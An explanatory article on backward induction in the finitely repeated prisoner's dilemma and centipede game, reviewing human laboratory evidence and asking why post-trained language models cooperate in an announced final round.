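# Why Post-Trained Language Models Keep Cooperating When Backward Induction Says Defect

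## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the argument from the last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get credit for discovering the game, in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor so that an audience of psychologists could follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher began by having two colleagues play the game 100 times in a row, and the two did not settle into constant defection.

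Researchers now run similar experiments on large language models. Many of these models cooperate too, and some do so even when told that the round is the last. Game theory predicts that a player who cares only about points will defect. This prediction comes from reasoning backward from the last round, and some steps in that reasoning require much stronger assumptions than others.

### A single round

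The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs below in his computer tournaments of the early 1980s. Many experiments on language models have used the same payoffs, including those in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026). The first number in each cell is the player's payoff, and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
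|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation.

To follow the argument, a player needs to know only its own payoffs. It does not have to predict the partner's move, know the partner's payoffs, or assume the partner is rational. But the argument applies only if the player cares solely about its own points. If a player values the partner's points as highly as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to it, mutual defection 2, and each mixed outcome 5. Cooperating is then the dominant move, so this player faces no dilemma even though the points in the table are the same.

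A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 points to 5 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 point to 0. It is the only equilibrium of the single game, even though both players would score higher if they both cooperated.

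### Ten rounds with an announced end

In the repeated game, the same two players play ten rounds. Both know the number of rounds from the start and see the result of each round before playing the next. Each player scores 30 points in total if both always cooperate, and 10 if both always defect. Repetition seems to give each player a good reason to cooperate, since a partner can answer a defection in one round by defecting in the next.

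Backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, removes that reason to cooperate. Lindgren and Verendel (2013) give the steps in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. No round follows round ten, so the players face the single game and both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning then applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Economists call this spread of defection from the end of the game to its beginning unravelling.

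Nash equilibrium is a rather weak test for a repeated game because it checks only the moves the players actually make. For example, a player who plans to cooperate only after having already cooperated twice will always defect, whatever the partner does. If the partner also always defects, this plan passes the test, even though cooperating with that partner after two cooperative moves would be a mistake. Reinhard Selten's stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires the two strategies to be best replies to each other from every point in the game onward, including points the players never reach. The ten-round dilemma has exactly one such equilibrium, in which both players defect in every round whatever has happened before. Other strategies pass the weaker test, but they also lead to defection in all ten rounds.

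### What the last round needs and what the earlier rounds need

The conclusion "defect from the start" combines two claims with different justifications. Lindgren and Verendel use a family of simple plans that makes the difference easy to see. A player following one of these plans cooperates up to a chosen round and then defects for the rest of the game. If the partner defects earlier, the player defects from then on. With the standard payoffs and ten rounds, a player earns the following totals, with the best in each column in bold.

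| Player's plan | Partner never defects first | Partner defects from round 10 | Partner defects from round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defect first | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| Defect from round 10 | **32** | 28 | 25 |
| Defect from round 9 | 30 | **30** | 26 |
| Defect from round 8 | 28 | 28 | **28** |
| Defect from round 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Defecting in round ten dominates never defecting first, because it never does worse, whichever partner the player meets. In round ten itself, defecting earns two points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and one point more if the partner defects. Pal and colleagues stress that this holds whatever a player believes about its partner, and so does not require assuming that the partner is rational.

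Defecting from round nine beats waiting for round ten only if the partner plans to defect from round nine or round ten. It makes no difference if the partner defects earlier, and it loses two points if the partner would have cooperated to the end. The bottom row shows how many points a player can lose by following the full argument when the partner does not. A player who defects from round one against a willing cooperator ends with 14 points, compared with 32 for defecting only in the last round.

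Before the last round, the argument for defecting depends on what each player believes about the other. To defect in round nine, a player must believe that cooperating now will not make the partner cooperate in round ten. This follows if the partner is rational and will defect in round ten anyway. To defect in round eight, the player must also believe that the partner believes the player to be rational. Each earlier round adds another layer of belief, so round one requires nine. The usual assumption, common knowledge of rationality, is stronger still: both players are rational, both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* argues that the backward induction solution does not require full common knowledge of rationality in games where players take turns.

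The argument also requires each player to keep expecting defection after eight rounds of mutual cooperation. Lindgren and Verendel ask what a player should conclude if the partner cooperates in round one. Such a partner is plainly not following the equilibrium, so cooperating for a while may earn more points. The economist Ken Binmore had argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily keep to backward induction once someone had departed from it. Robert Aumann defended the argument in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The theorem does not show that a player and its actual partner have this common knowledge, and even a slight doubt about it can make early cooperation rational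 for a purely selfish player.

Cooperation in the early rounds and cooperation in round ten therefore need separate explanations. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth may doubt that the partner will reason all the way back to the first round. A player who cooperates in round ten gives up one or two points whatever the partner does, so no belief about the partner's move can explain the choice. Either the player wants something other than its own points, or it has failed to work out what the last round implies or to act on it.

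### The centipede game

Some experiments use a related game, the centipede, in which the players take turns and may stop at any move. Aumann's version with four moves looks like this, with Ann's payoff first and Bob's second:

```
Ann --go on--> Bob --go on--> Ann --go on--> Bob --go on--> 6, 5
 |              |              |              |
stop           stop           stop           stop
 |              |              |              |
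2, 1           1, 4           4, 3           3, 6
```

At the last move Bob gets 6 for stopping and 5 for going on, so he stops. Ann can foresee this at the third move, where stopping gives her 4 and going on leaves her with 3, so she stops there. By the same reasoning Bob stops at the second move and Ann at the first. They leave with 2 and 1 when they could have had 6 and 5. Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998) proved that Ann stops at once if it is common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally at every move they actually reach. When McKelvey and Palfrey had people play a version of the game in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, the first movers did not stop at once. The centipede separates the two puzzles as the repeated dilemma does. Bob's last choice depends only on his own payoffs, while every earlier choice depends on what the mover expects the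 other player to do.

### Hidden and random ends

Backward induction starts from a known last round. If the game continues with some fixed probability after every round, no round is certain to be the last, so the argument cannot begin. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium even between selfish players, provided each player's cooperation depends on the other's.

Two strategies recur throughout the research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and copies the partner's previous move in each later round. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

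Whether cooperation can be sustained depends on the probability *p* that another round follows. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates expects 3 points in each round played, or 3/(1 − *p*) in total. A player who defects gets 5 points at once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. Tit-for-tat requires a higher *p* because it forgives. A player can defect once, accept one round of punishment and return to cooperation, getting 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3. There is no gain from this if 3 + 3*p* is at least 5, so *p* must be at least two thirds. At or above these thresholds, two players of grim trigger or two players of tit-for-tat are in Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so a random end allows cooperation but does not make it the only rational course.

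Small differences in the rules thus determine whether cooperation is surprising. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), the models read that there is a 70% chance of at least one more round, which is above both thresholds for the standard payoffs. Hiding the exact length does not always prevent backward induction, because if both players know an upper limit, the induction can start from there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this observation to Gregory Kavka in 1983.

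An earlier version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described a game of hidden length with a known upper limit. Every game had actually run for fifteen rounds, and the prompt had given the models no information about the length. The models cooperated through round fifteen without knowing it was the last, so the corrected paper no longer treats their cooperation as a departure from equilibrium.

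### How a language model comes to play

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it in stages, first having it predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions. Given the rules of a game, it may continue with a move, more rules, or something that resembles a textbook page.

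Post-training is the training that follows pretraining and turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to produce similar ones. Developers then train the model on preferences or rewards. The model generates answers, people or automatic graders rate them, and the training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely.

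Developers can do this second step in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the separate model. Group relative policy optimization samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

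Companies usually release only the finished assistant, which makes it hard to tell where a habit of cooperating came from. Some developers also release the earlier stages, so *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) could compare seven model families at three points: the base model, the model after training on demonstrations, and the model after preference or reward training. One family begins with Meta's Llama 3.1 base model and continues through two stages of Tülu 3.

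A reasoning model has had further training to write out extended reasoning before it answers. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) classify Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o as non-reasoning models, and Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 as reasoning models. They warn that the newer models also differ from the older ones in training data, size, human-feedback training and safety tuning. If the two groups play differently, extended reasoning may be only part of the cause.

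To make a model play, researchers write a program that sends it a prompt containing the rules, the history so far and a question. The program reads the model's move, calculates the points, adds the result to the history and sends the longer prompt for the next round. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, the model has no other record of the game. They describe the game as "an interaction with another agent", call the two options L and R, list the payoffs and ask for a single letter with no explanation. Their prompt never mentions prisoners, cooperation or defection. One version contains the line "The interaction lasts 10 rounds". A second version adds "at least" before the number, which is enough to make the last round unknown.

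Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, randomises the option labels, while de Melo and colleagues give the game a cover story about a green project and a blue one. The partner may be a copy of the same model (self-play), a different model, or a program that follows a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat (a scripted opponent).

The basic prompt of Pal and colleagues tells the model that its final reward is its total points, but doesn't tell it to maximize that total. The theory assumes a player who wants points, and with a prompt like this the experimenter can only assume that the model is such a player.

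### Three kinds of endgame

Current models differ in how they play the last round. In results from January 2026, Pal and colleagues had five models play all possible pairings over ten rounds, with the number of rounds announced. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in all ten, even though defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. No model defected before the last round, so the unravelling that backward induction predicts did not occur.

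In April 2026 Affonso reported a wider spread of behavior among 25 models in ten-round cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round and then always defected, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of the final rounds. GPT-5 Nano defected in almost every round, as an equilibrium player would, but Affonso interprets this as the model deciding each round separately, which would involve no backward induction.

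The split persists among newer reasoning models. In October 2026 de Melo and colleagues described twenty-round games against scripted opponents, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. When the opponent had been generous, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, while Gemini 3's choice depended on the opponent's reputation and, if that was bad, on its facial expression. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up at least one point each time by cooperating, though the opponent had no later round in which to reward or punish it.

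## Why people cooperate before the end, in theory and in the laboratory

People also cooperate in repeated dilemmas with a known end, as many experiments had shown by the early 1980s. Often, both players cooperated for at least part of the game and earned more than they would have in equilibrium. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) tried to explain this by changing only what the players know about each other, while still assuming that they are rational and selfish.

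### A small chance of meeting tit-for-tat

In a simplified case, the partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, and *p* now stands for the probability the player assigns to tit-for-tat. The game lasts *N* rounds with the standard payoffs, and the player compares two plans.

| Player's plan | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the partner defects, and defect in the last round in any case | 3*N* + 2 | *N* − 1 |
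| Always defect | *N* + 4 | *N* |

Against tit-for-tat, the cooperative plan earns 3 points in every round but the last and 5 in the last. Constant defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. If the partner always defects, the cooperative plan earns one point less than constant defection, because the player gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and then defects too.

The cooperative plan therefore gains 2*N* − 2 points with probability *p* and loses 1 point with probability 1 − *p*. It is better when *p* is greater than 1/(2*N* − 1). In a two-round game, the player must think tit-for-tat more than one-third likely. In a ten-round game, the threshold is 1/19, or about 5%, because the player risks 1 point to gain 18.

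A selfish player who thinks the partner may be playing tit-for-tat still defects in round ten, the last round, because tit-for-tat can reward cooperation only in a later round. Kreps and colleagues note that even if the partner is certain to be playing tit-for-tat, a selfish player with the payoffs they chose should defect in the final round, and only then. Their model can explain nine rounds of cooperation followed by a defection, which is how Gemini 3 Pro played in Affonso's experiments, but not why a selfish player would cooperate in the tenth.

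In the full model, the partner either plays tit-for-tat or is rational and selfish, and a selfish partner has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If he defects where tit-for-tat would have cooperated, both players know from then on that both are rational, so by backward induction they defect in every remaining round. As long as he copies tit-for-tat, the other player cannot rule out that he is a tit-for-tat player. With many rounds to go, continuing the imitation is worth more to him than the one-time gain from defecting, so he plays exactly as tit-for-tat would and the other player learns nothing about which type he is.

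Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit. The limit depends on the payoffs and the initial probability of tit-for-tat, but not on the length of the game, so the extra rounds of a longer game are mostly cooperative. With the standard payoffs and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, their formula guarantees cooperation only while more than 63 rounds remain, so it guarantees nothing about a ten-round game. They acknowledge that the actual number of rounds with defection can be much lower than the limit.

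Cooperation can continue even when the player knows that the partner is not a tit-for-tat player, as long as the partner isn't sure that the player knows. The partner keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the player, and the player goes along with it because both of them profit. Kreps and colleagues add further layers of this uncertainty and get the same result each time. Cooperation breaks down only when it is common knowledge that the partner is not a tit-for-tat player.

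They also try a version in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. This works less well. Both players must have this doubt, because if only one does, the result is defection throughout. Even when both do, cooperation is only one of several equilibria, and it happens only if each player expects it.

Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, point to a different weakness in the reputation argument, which is that it requires a different special type of player for each game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the type is a tit-for-tat player. In the related chain-store puzzle, it is a monopolist who always fights new competitors. A theorist who chooses the type after seeing how people play can make the argument fit many kinds of behavior.

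### Settling for nearly the best

Roy Radner proposed in 1986 that players may be content to come close to the best possible payoff. With the standard payoffs, two players who both plan to cooperate for all ten rounds earn 30 points each, and the best reply to such a partner earns 32. Two players who both plan to defect from round six earn 20 each, and the best reply earns 22. Defecting one round before the partner gains exactly 2 points, whichever round after the first they had both planned to defect from. A player who will not change plans for 2 points has no reason to start the unravelling, and those 2 points are a smaller share of the total in a longer game.

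Radner's idea allows cooperation in the last round, unlike the tit-for-tat version of the reputation model, but this depends on when the player compares the payoffs. For someone choosing a plan for the whole game, cooperating in the last round means a small loss of two points out of 32. Someone who has reached round ten and looks only at that round is choosing between 3 points and 5.

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) tested a related prediction by changing how quickly players could respond. Subjects played for 60 seconds, earning points continuously, and could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. In most versions of this game, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into eight rounds, cooperation was less than half as high, and in single-round games it was close to zero. Cooperation rose almost linearly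 as they divided the minute into more rounds. The end of the game was equally certain in every version, but faster responses reduced how much a player could gain by defecting before the partner reacted.

In 1985, Abraham Neyman explained cooperation by limits on memory. He modelled each player as a machine with a limited number of internal states. A machine needs at least ten states to cooperate nine times with a cooperative partner and then defect in round ten, because it has to count the rounds. If it has only nine, its first defection can come no later than round nine. Against grim trigger with the standard payoffs, defecting in round nine earns 30 points, the same as cooperating throughout. Two grim-trigger players limited in this way are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round, including the last. In a later paper, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*,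 Neyman showed that, even without limiting the players' memory, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation.

### What to conclude from a surprising move

Aumann's proof did not end the argument Binmore had started over backward induction. In *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989), the philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden asked what happens to the players' beliefs if one of them cooperates in the first round. Both may begin by believing that both are rational, that both believe this, and so on. Cooperation contradicts that set of beliefs, so the other player has to give up at least one of them. A player deciding whether to cooperate therefore can't assume that the partner would keep reasoning as before, but backward induction depends on that assumption to predict what would happen after cooperation.

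Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, recount a similar objection by the economist Philip Reny about the centipede game. Even if the players share a belief in each other's rationality at the start, that belief cannot survive the first player's decision to continue. Later play then need not follow backward induction, so the decision to continue may have been rational.

Aumann's 1995 theorem avoids the difficulty by assuming that players would choose rationally at every point, including points that rational play never reaches. His critics doubt that a player who has just seen the partner act irrationally should keep assuming that the partner will choose rationally. Aumann wrote that most people would respond to this kind of result by saying that "if this is rationality, they want none of it."

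Lindgren and Verendel studied this question with simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies spread and a few players switch strategy at random. With only the cooperate-then-defect plans from the previous section, and sufficiently rare random switches, the population has a stable state of defection from round one. They then added two more strategies. "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds whatever the partner does, and "followers" defect first but respond to an invitation to cooperate. Every equilibrium still consisted of defection throughout, but for many payoffs the population never settled into one, and cooperation repeatedly collapsed and returned. Followers score as well as constant defectors while everyone defects, so their numbers can drift upward until inviting them to cooperate raises a player's score.

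### What experience does to cooperation

In an experiment that Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, people played 25 games of ten rounds each, with a new partner for every game. They gradually came to cooperate until one of them defected, after which both defected to the end. This pattern described 17.8% of play in the first five games and 95.6% in the last five. The average round in which players intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, as if they were learning backward induction one step at a time.

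Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, have reservations about those two averages because Selten and Stoecker inferred some of the intentions from players' written comments and expectations, and because the players included in the average changed from game to game.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), tested the reputation model directly. One group played 20 ten-round games against each other. In a second group, each player had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and in a third the chance was 0.1%. A fourth group played 200 single rounds with changing partners. Cooperation was highest in the 50% group in almost every round and lowest in the single-round group, as the model predicts. By the end of the session, fewer than 10% of players in each of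 the three repeated-game groups cooperated in the last round. Even the 50% group, which had cooperated in earlier rounds, mostly stopped once tit-for-tat could no longer reciprocate.

But players began defecting later with experience, the opposite of what Selten and Stoecker found. In the group without computers, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last. First-round cooperation rose from 36% to 86%, while last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero.

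Embrey and colleagues worked out why the two results only seem to conflict. They re-analyzed the raw data of five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one at New York University, in which each person played 20 or 30 games. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they adopt a threshold plan, cooperating with a cooperative partner up to some round and defecting from then on. As they give up the erratic early defections, the average first defection tends to move later, even while the threshold moves earlier. Whether the average ends up moving later or earlier depends on the payoffs, the length of the game and how long the experiment runs.

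The new experiment used two sets of payoffs and two game lengths. In the easy version, mutual cooperation paid 51, mutual defection 39, defecting on a cooperator 63 and cooperating with a defector 22. In the hard version, the last two figures were 87 and 5. For each combination, Embrey and colleagues calculated the minimum probability a player must assign to the partner playing grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to do as well as constant defection. This is nearly the same calculation as the one for the threshold for *p* above, except that the player doesn't plan to defect at the end. With the standard payoffs and ten rounds, the minimum probability is 1/17, or about 6%.

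| Game | Belief needed | Round 1, games 1–15 | Round 1, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

In the two middle rows, the rates of first-round cooperation in the hard game of eight rounds and the easy game of four were not statistically different. Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds, but if so, the eight-round game should have produced more first-round cooperation. A longer game seems mainly to make cooperation more profitable if the partner turns out to be willing.

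In the easy eight-round game, cooperation unravelled slowly, falling first in the last round, then in the seventh, and then in the sixth. Among pairs who got past the first round, the most common point of breakdown moved about one round earlier every ten games. First-round cooperation was still close to 90% after thirty games. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated a thousand games. In the simulations, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round version could stay above 80% for a very long time, while overall cooperation in the other three versions soon dropped below 10%.

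Last-round cooperation in the older experiments followed a similar course. It ranged from 10% to 37% in the first game people played under a given set of rules, and by the last game it was 12% or less in nine of the eleven versions. One exception, at 27%, was an experiment in which people played only two repeated games. The other, at 23%, was the version of Friedman and Oprea's eight-round game in which players had the least to gain from defecting. These rates are the relevant comparison for judging whether a model that always cooperates in round ten is imitating people.

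Embrey and colleagues also found no one who cooperated regardless of what the partner did. The most cooperative person in their experiment defected at least 34 times, including at least 15 times in the last ten games.

Some experimental results are hard to explain with the reputation model. Cox and colleagues (2015) used a version of the game in which one player moves first in each round, and showed the first movers how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have removed much of the uncertainty the model relies on, yet cooperation increased. Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams of two discuss each choice in writing and studied their messages. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents would, without considering that the opponents might have the same idea. They reasoned only one step back, which is enough to produce early cooperation and late defection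 without a reputation to protect or full backward induction.

### A month of ten-round games

Thirty games may be too few to show where unravelling ends. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited 113 people online to play 20 ten-round games a day on 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1. Ninety-four people completed the experiment, playing an average of 375 games each.

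For the first week, the results resembled those of other experiments. Players adopted threshold plans and moved their thresholds earlier, and cooperation in rounds nine and ten declined. From the seventh day on, however, Mao and colleagues found no significant day-to-day change in when players first defected. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout the experiment.

They attribute this to 36 of the 94 players, whom they call resilient cooperators. In at least 80% of their games from day seven onward, these players cooperated through all ten rounds unless their partner defected first. This cost them money, and from the second day on they earned less than the other players every day. Between 15% and 20% of games contained no defection, so at least that share of round-ten choices must have been cooperative. That is several times the rate Embrey and colleagues found among practiced players.

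The other 58 players mostly behaved as the reputation model predicts selfish players will. They cooperated early because enough partners would cooperate in return, and defected near the end. In a simulation without resilient cooperators, cooperation among selfish learners unravelled almost to round one over 400 games. When resilient cooperators made up 40% of the population, the learners most often settled on defecting from round nine, and this remained stable for 4,000 games. The critical share of resilient cooperators was about 10%, so a minority willing to lose points at the end can keep early cooperation profitable for everyone else.

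In a survey at the end, the resilient players gave different reasons for cooperating. Some mentioned the other person's earnings, and others fairness or guilt at defecting first. Some thought cooperation was the sensible policy in such a long experiment, and a few offered no reason beyond the rule they followed. The experiment's length could have mattered because each day's session had fewer than 60 people, so over 400 games a player would meet the same anonymous partners about seven times or more. To players who guessed this, round ten may not have felt entirely like the end. Mao and colleagues leave open whether cooperation would last among people who never expected to meet again. They also point out that one day of data would have led them to overcount conditional cooperators, because some people who began that way gave up after repeated defections in the final rounds.

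### Chess players and the centipede

A person who cooperates early may have worked out the equilibrium and rejected it, or never worked it out. The centipede game gives researchers another way to tell these apart. In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiments, fewer than 10% of players stopped at the first move even after ten games, and in the longer version fewer than 2% did. Players became more likely to stop as the pile of money grew. Only one of 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity, according to a Caltech account. McKelvey and Palfrey's explanation resembles that of Kreps and colleagues. They argue that if players believe there is a small chance that the other is an altruist, a selfish player benefits from continuing for a while. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the experiment and found somewhat faster unravelling.

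*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) summarizes the experiments, in which players overwhelmingly continue at their first opportunity if the total payoff grows as the game continues, but mostly stop if it stays constant.

Levitt and colleagues more directly separated the ability to reason backward from the willingness to cooperate. In 2008 they recruited 206 chess players, including 26 grandmasters, at two American tournaments and had them play the centipede game and a game called race to 100. In one version of the race, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Finding this strategy takes ten steps of backward reasoning. Because the loser always gets nothing, neither generosity nor trust should affect the choice.

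Nearly 60% of the chess players solved that version. In the centipede, only 3.9% stopped at the first move, and none of the players who had reasoned perfectly in the race did so. Those players continued 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as players who had shown no skill at backward induction, so for them, at least, continuing was not a failure to reason backward.

In an earlier experiment, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that 69% of games between chess players ended at the first move, and that all 26 grandmasters who could stop there did. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped there. Levin and Zhang can fit both results with one model by varying the probability each player assigns to the opponent being naive. In the earlier data, that probability comes out highest when students play students and lowest when chess players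 play each other, which is plausible. But Levin and Zhang estimated these beliefs from the players' moves, so although different expectations could have produced the two results, the fit doesn't establish that the two groups of chess players held them.

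## Three explanations and what each predicts

Levitt and colleagues needed a second game, the race to 100, to find out whether chess players who continued in the centipede game could reason backward at all. The same doubt arises when a language model cooperates in an announced last round. Post-training may have given the model a prosocial disposition, or the model may have failed to work out the argument for defecting or to apply it. A third explanation, which does not arise for chess players, is that the model learned to play from text that people wrote and may be reproducing what people do, or write about doing, in such games. Each explanation can be made to fit almost any result unless we state what would count against it.

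### What each explanation claims

A prosocial disposition is a stable tendency to value fairness, the partner's payoff or returning cooperation, even when this lowers one's own payoff. A model with such a disposition can work out that defecting in the last round would earn it more and cooperate anyway. This explanation has two parts, and either could be wrong without the other. The first is that the tendency is stable, so it should survive changes that don't affect the payoffs or the partner's behavior, such as renaming the actions. The second is that post-training produced it, so the base model should show less of it. Affonso suggests that models absorb cooperative norms during pretraining and that later training shifts the balance between cooperative and competitive aims. In that case, the disposition would be real, but post-training would not have created it.

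Failed reasoning means that the model would defect for the extra points if it reasoned correctly. It may overlook that the round is the last, fail to compare the payoffs, or compare them and still play as it did in earlier rounds. The failure must be elementary, because round ten is the last and requires no looking ahead. A player who can look only a round or two ahead may well cooperate early, but that limit can't explain cooperation in round ten. Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes this point against theories of limited foresight, which predict defection in the last round as long as the player understands that round.

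Random error alone is not enough to explain cooperation either. In the usual model of noisy choice, a player picks the action with the higher payoff more than half the time, and the choice approaches a coin toss as noise increases. A selfish player therefore never cooperates in the last round more than half the time. If a model cooperates more often than that, something must be biasing its errors toward cooperation.

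According to the imitation explanation, the model does whatever its training text makes likely. If it reproduces how people act, it should cooperate with cooperators, retaliate against defectors and cooperate much less in the last round, when experienced players rarely cooperate. If it reproduces how people write about these games, it may follow whichever text the prompt most resembles, such as a textbook proof that both players defect or an essay praising tit-for-tat. This second version can explain almost any result after the fact, so it is testable only when tied to something an experimenter can change, such as the wording of the prompt.

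*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that uses models as stand-ins for human subjects. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direct test of whether open models reproduce human patterns of cooperation. The models play 100 rounds with actions called blue and yellow, either against one fixed opponent or against opponents that change each round.

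Another possible explanation is that the model has a goal other than scoring the stated points, such as giving the answer a user would approve of or reaching the largest joint total. Such a model need not care about its partner, and it may know that defecting scores higher. An explicit instruction to score as many points as possible should change its play.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Failed reasoning alone doesn't explain why a model cooperates rather than defects. The model also needs a default, which imitation or training could supply. Post-training may also build on imitation, since a base model can continue a game in many ways and training on preferred answers may make the friendly continuations more likely. A strong enough disposition to cooperate might even keep a model from working through the backward induction. Affonso concedes a related ambiguity about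 models that cooperate in the final round. They may value cooperation for itself or lack the inclination to apply backward induction to it, and Affonso's design cannot distinguish the two.

### Altruism, duty and reciprocity

The word "prosocial" covers motives that lead to different play. The last round shows the differences most clearly.

A simple altruist adds *w* times its partner's points to its own. With the standard payoffs, if the partner cooperates, the altruist values cooperating at 3 + 3*w* and defecting at 5, so it cooperates if *w* is at least 2/3. If the partner defects, it values cooperating at 5*w* and defecting at 1 + *w*, so it cooperates if *w* is at least 1/4.

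A simple altruist has a lower threshold for cooperating with defectors because it considers only the payoffs, not what the partner deserves. By cooperating, it gives up 1 point to give a defector 4, or 2 points to give a cooperator 3. An altruist with *w* between 1/4 and 2/3 would cooperate with a known defector and defect on a known cooperator. Simple altruism therefore predicts at least as much cooperation with defectors as with cooperators.

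This order depends on the payoffs. It holds for the 7, 5, 3 and 2 that de Melo and colleagues used, which are the standard payoffs with 2 added to each. Chakraborty's experiment used payoffs of 2600, 2000, 1200 and 200. With those, the thresholds are 1/3 for cooperators and 5/7 for defectors, so a moderate altruist favors cooperators.

A reciprocator, by contrast, loses utility *g* when it betrays a cooperator. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth 5 − *g* instead of 5, so the reciprocator cooperates if *g* is above 2. Against a defector, there is nobody to betray, so it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and it defects however large *g* is.

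Two other motives from the economics literature fit the same scheme. Chakraborty's dutiful player gets a fixed bonus *d* for cooperating, whatever the partner does. Lu and colleagues use a Kantian player, which gives weight *κ* to the payoff it would get if the partner acted the same way, and weight 1 − *κ* to the payoff it expects.

| Motive | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
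|---|---|---|
| Altruism | *w* is at least 2/3 | *w* is at least 1/4 |
| Duty | *d* is at least 2 | *d* is at least 1 |
| Kantian weight | *κ* is at least 1/2 | *κ* is at least 1/3 |
| Reciprocity | *g* is above 2 | never |

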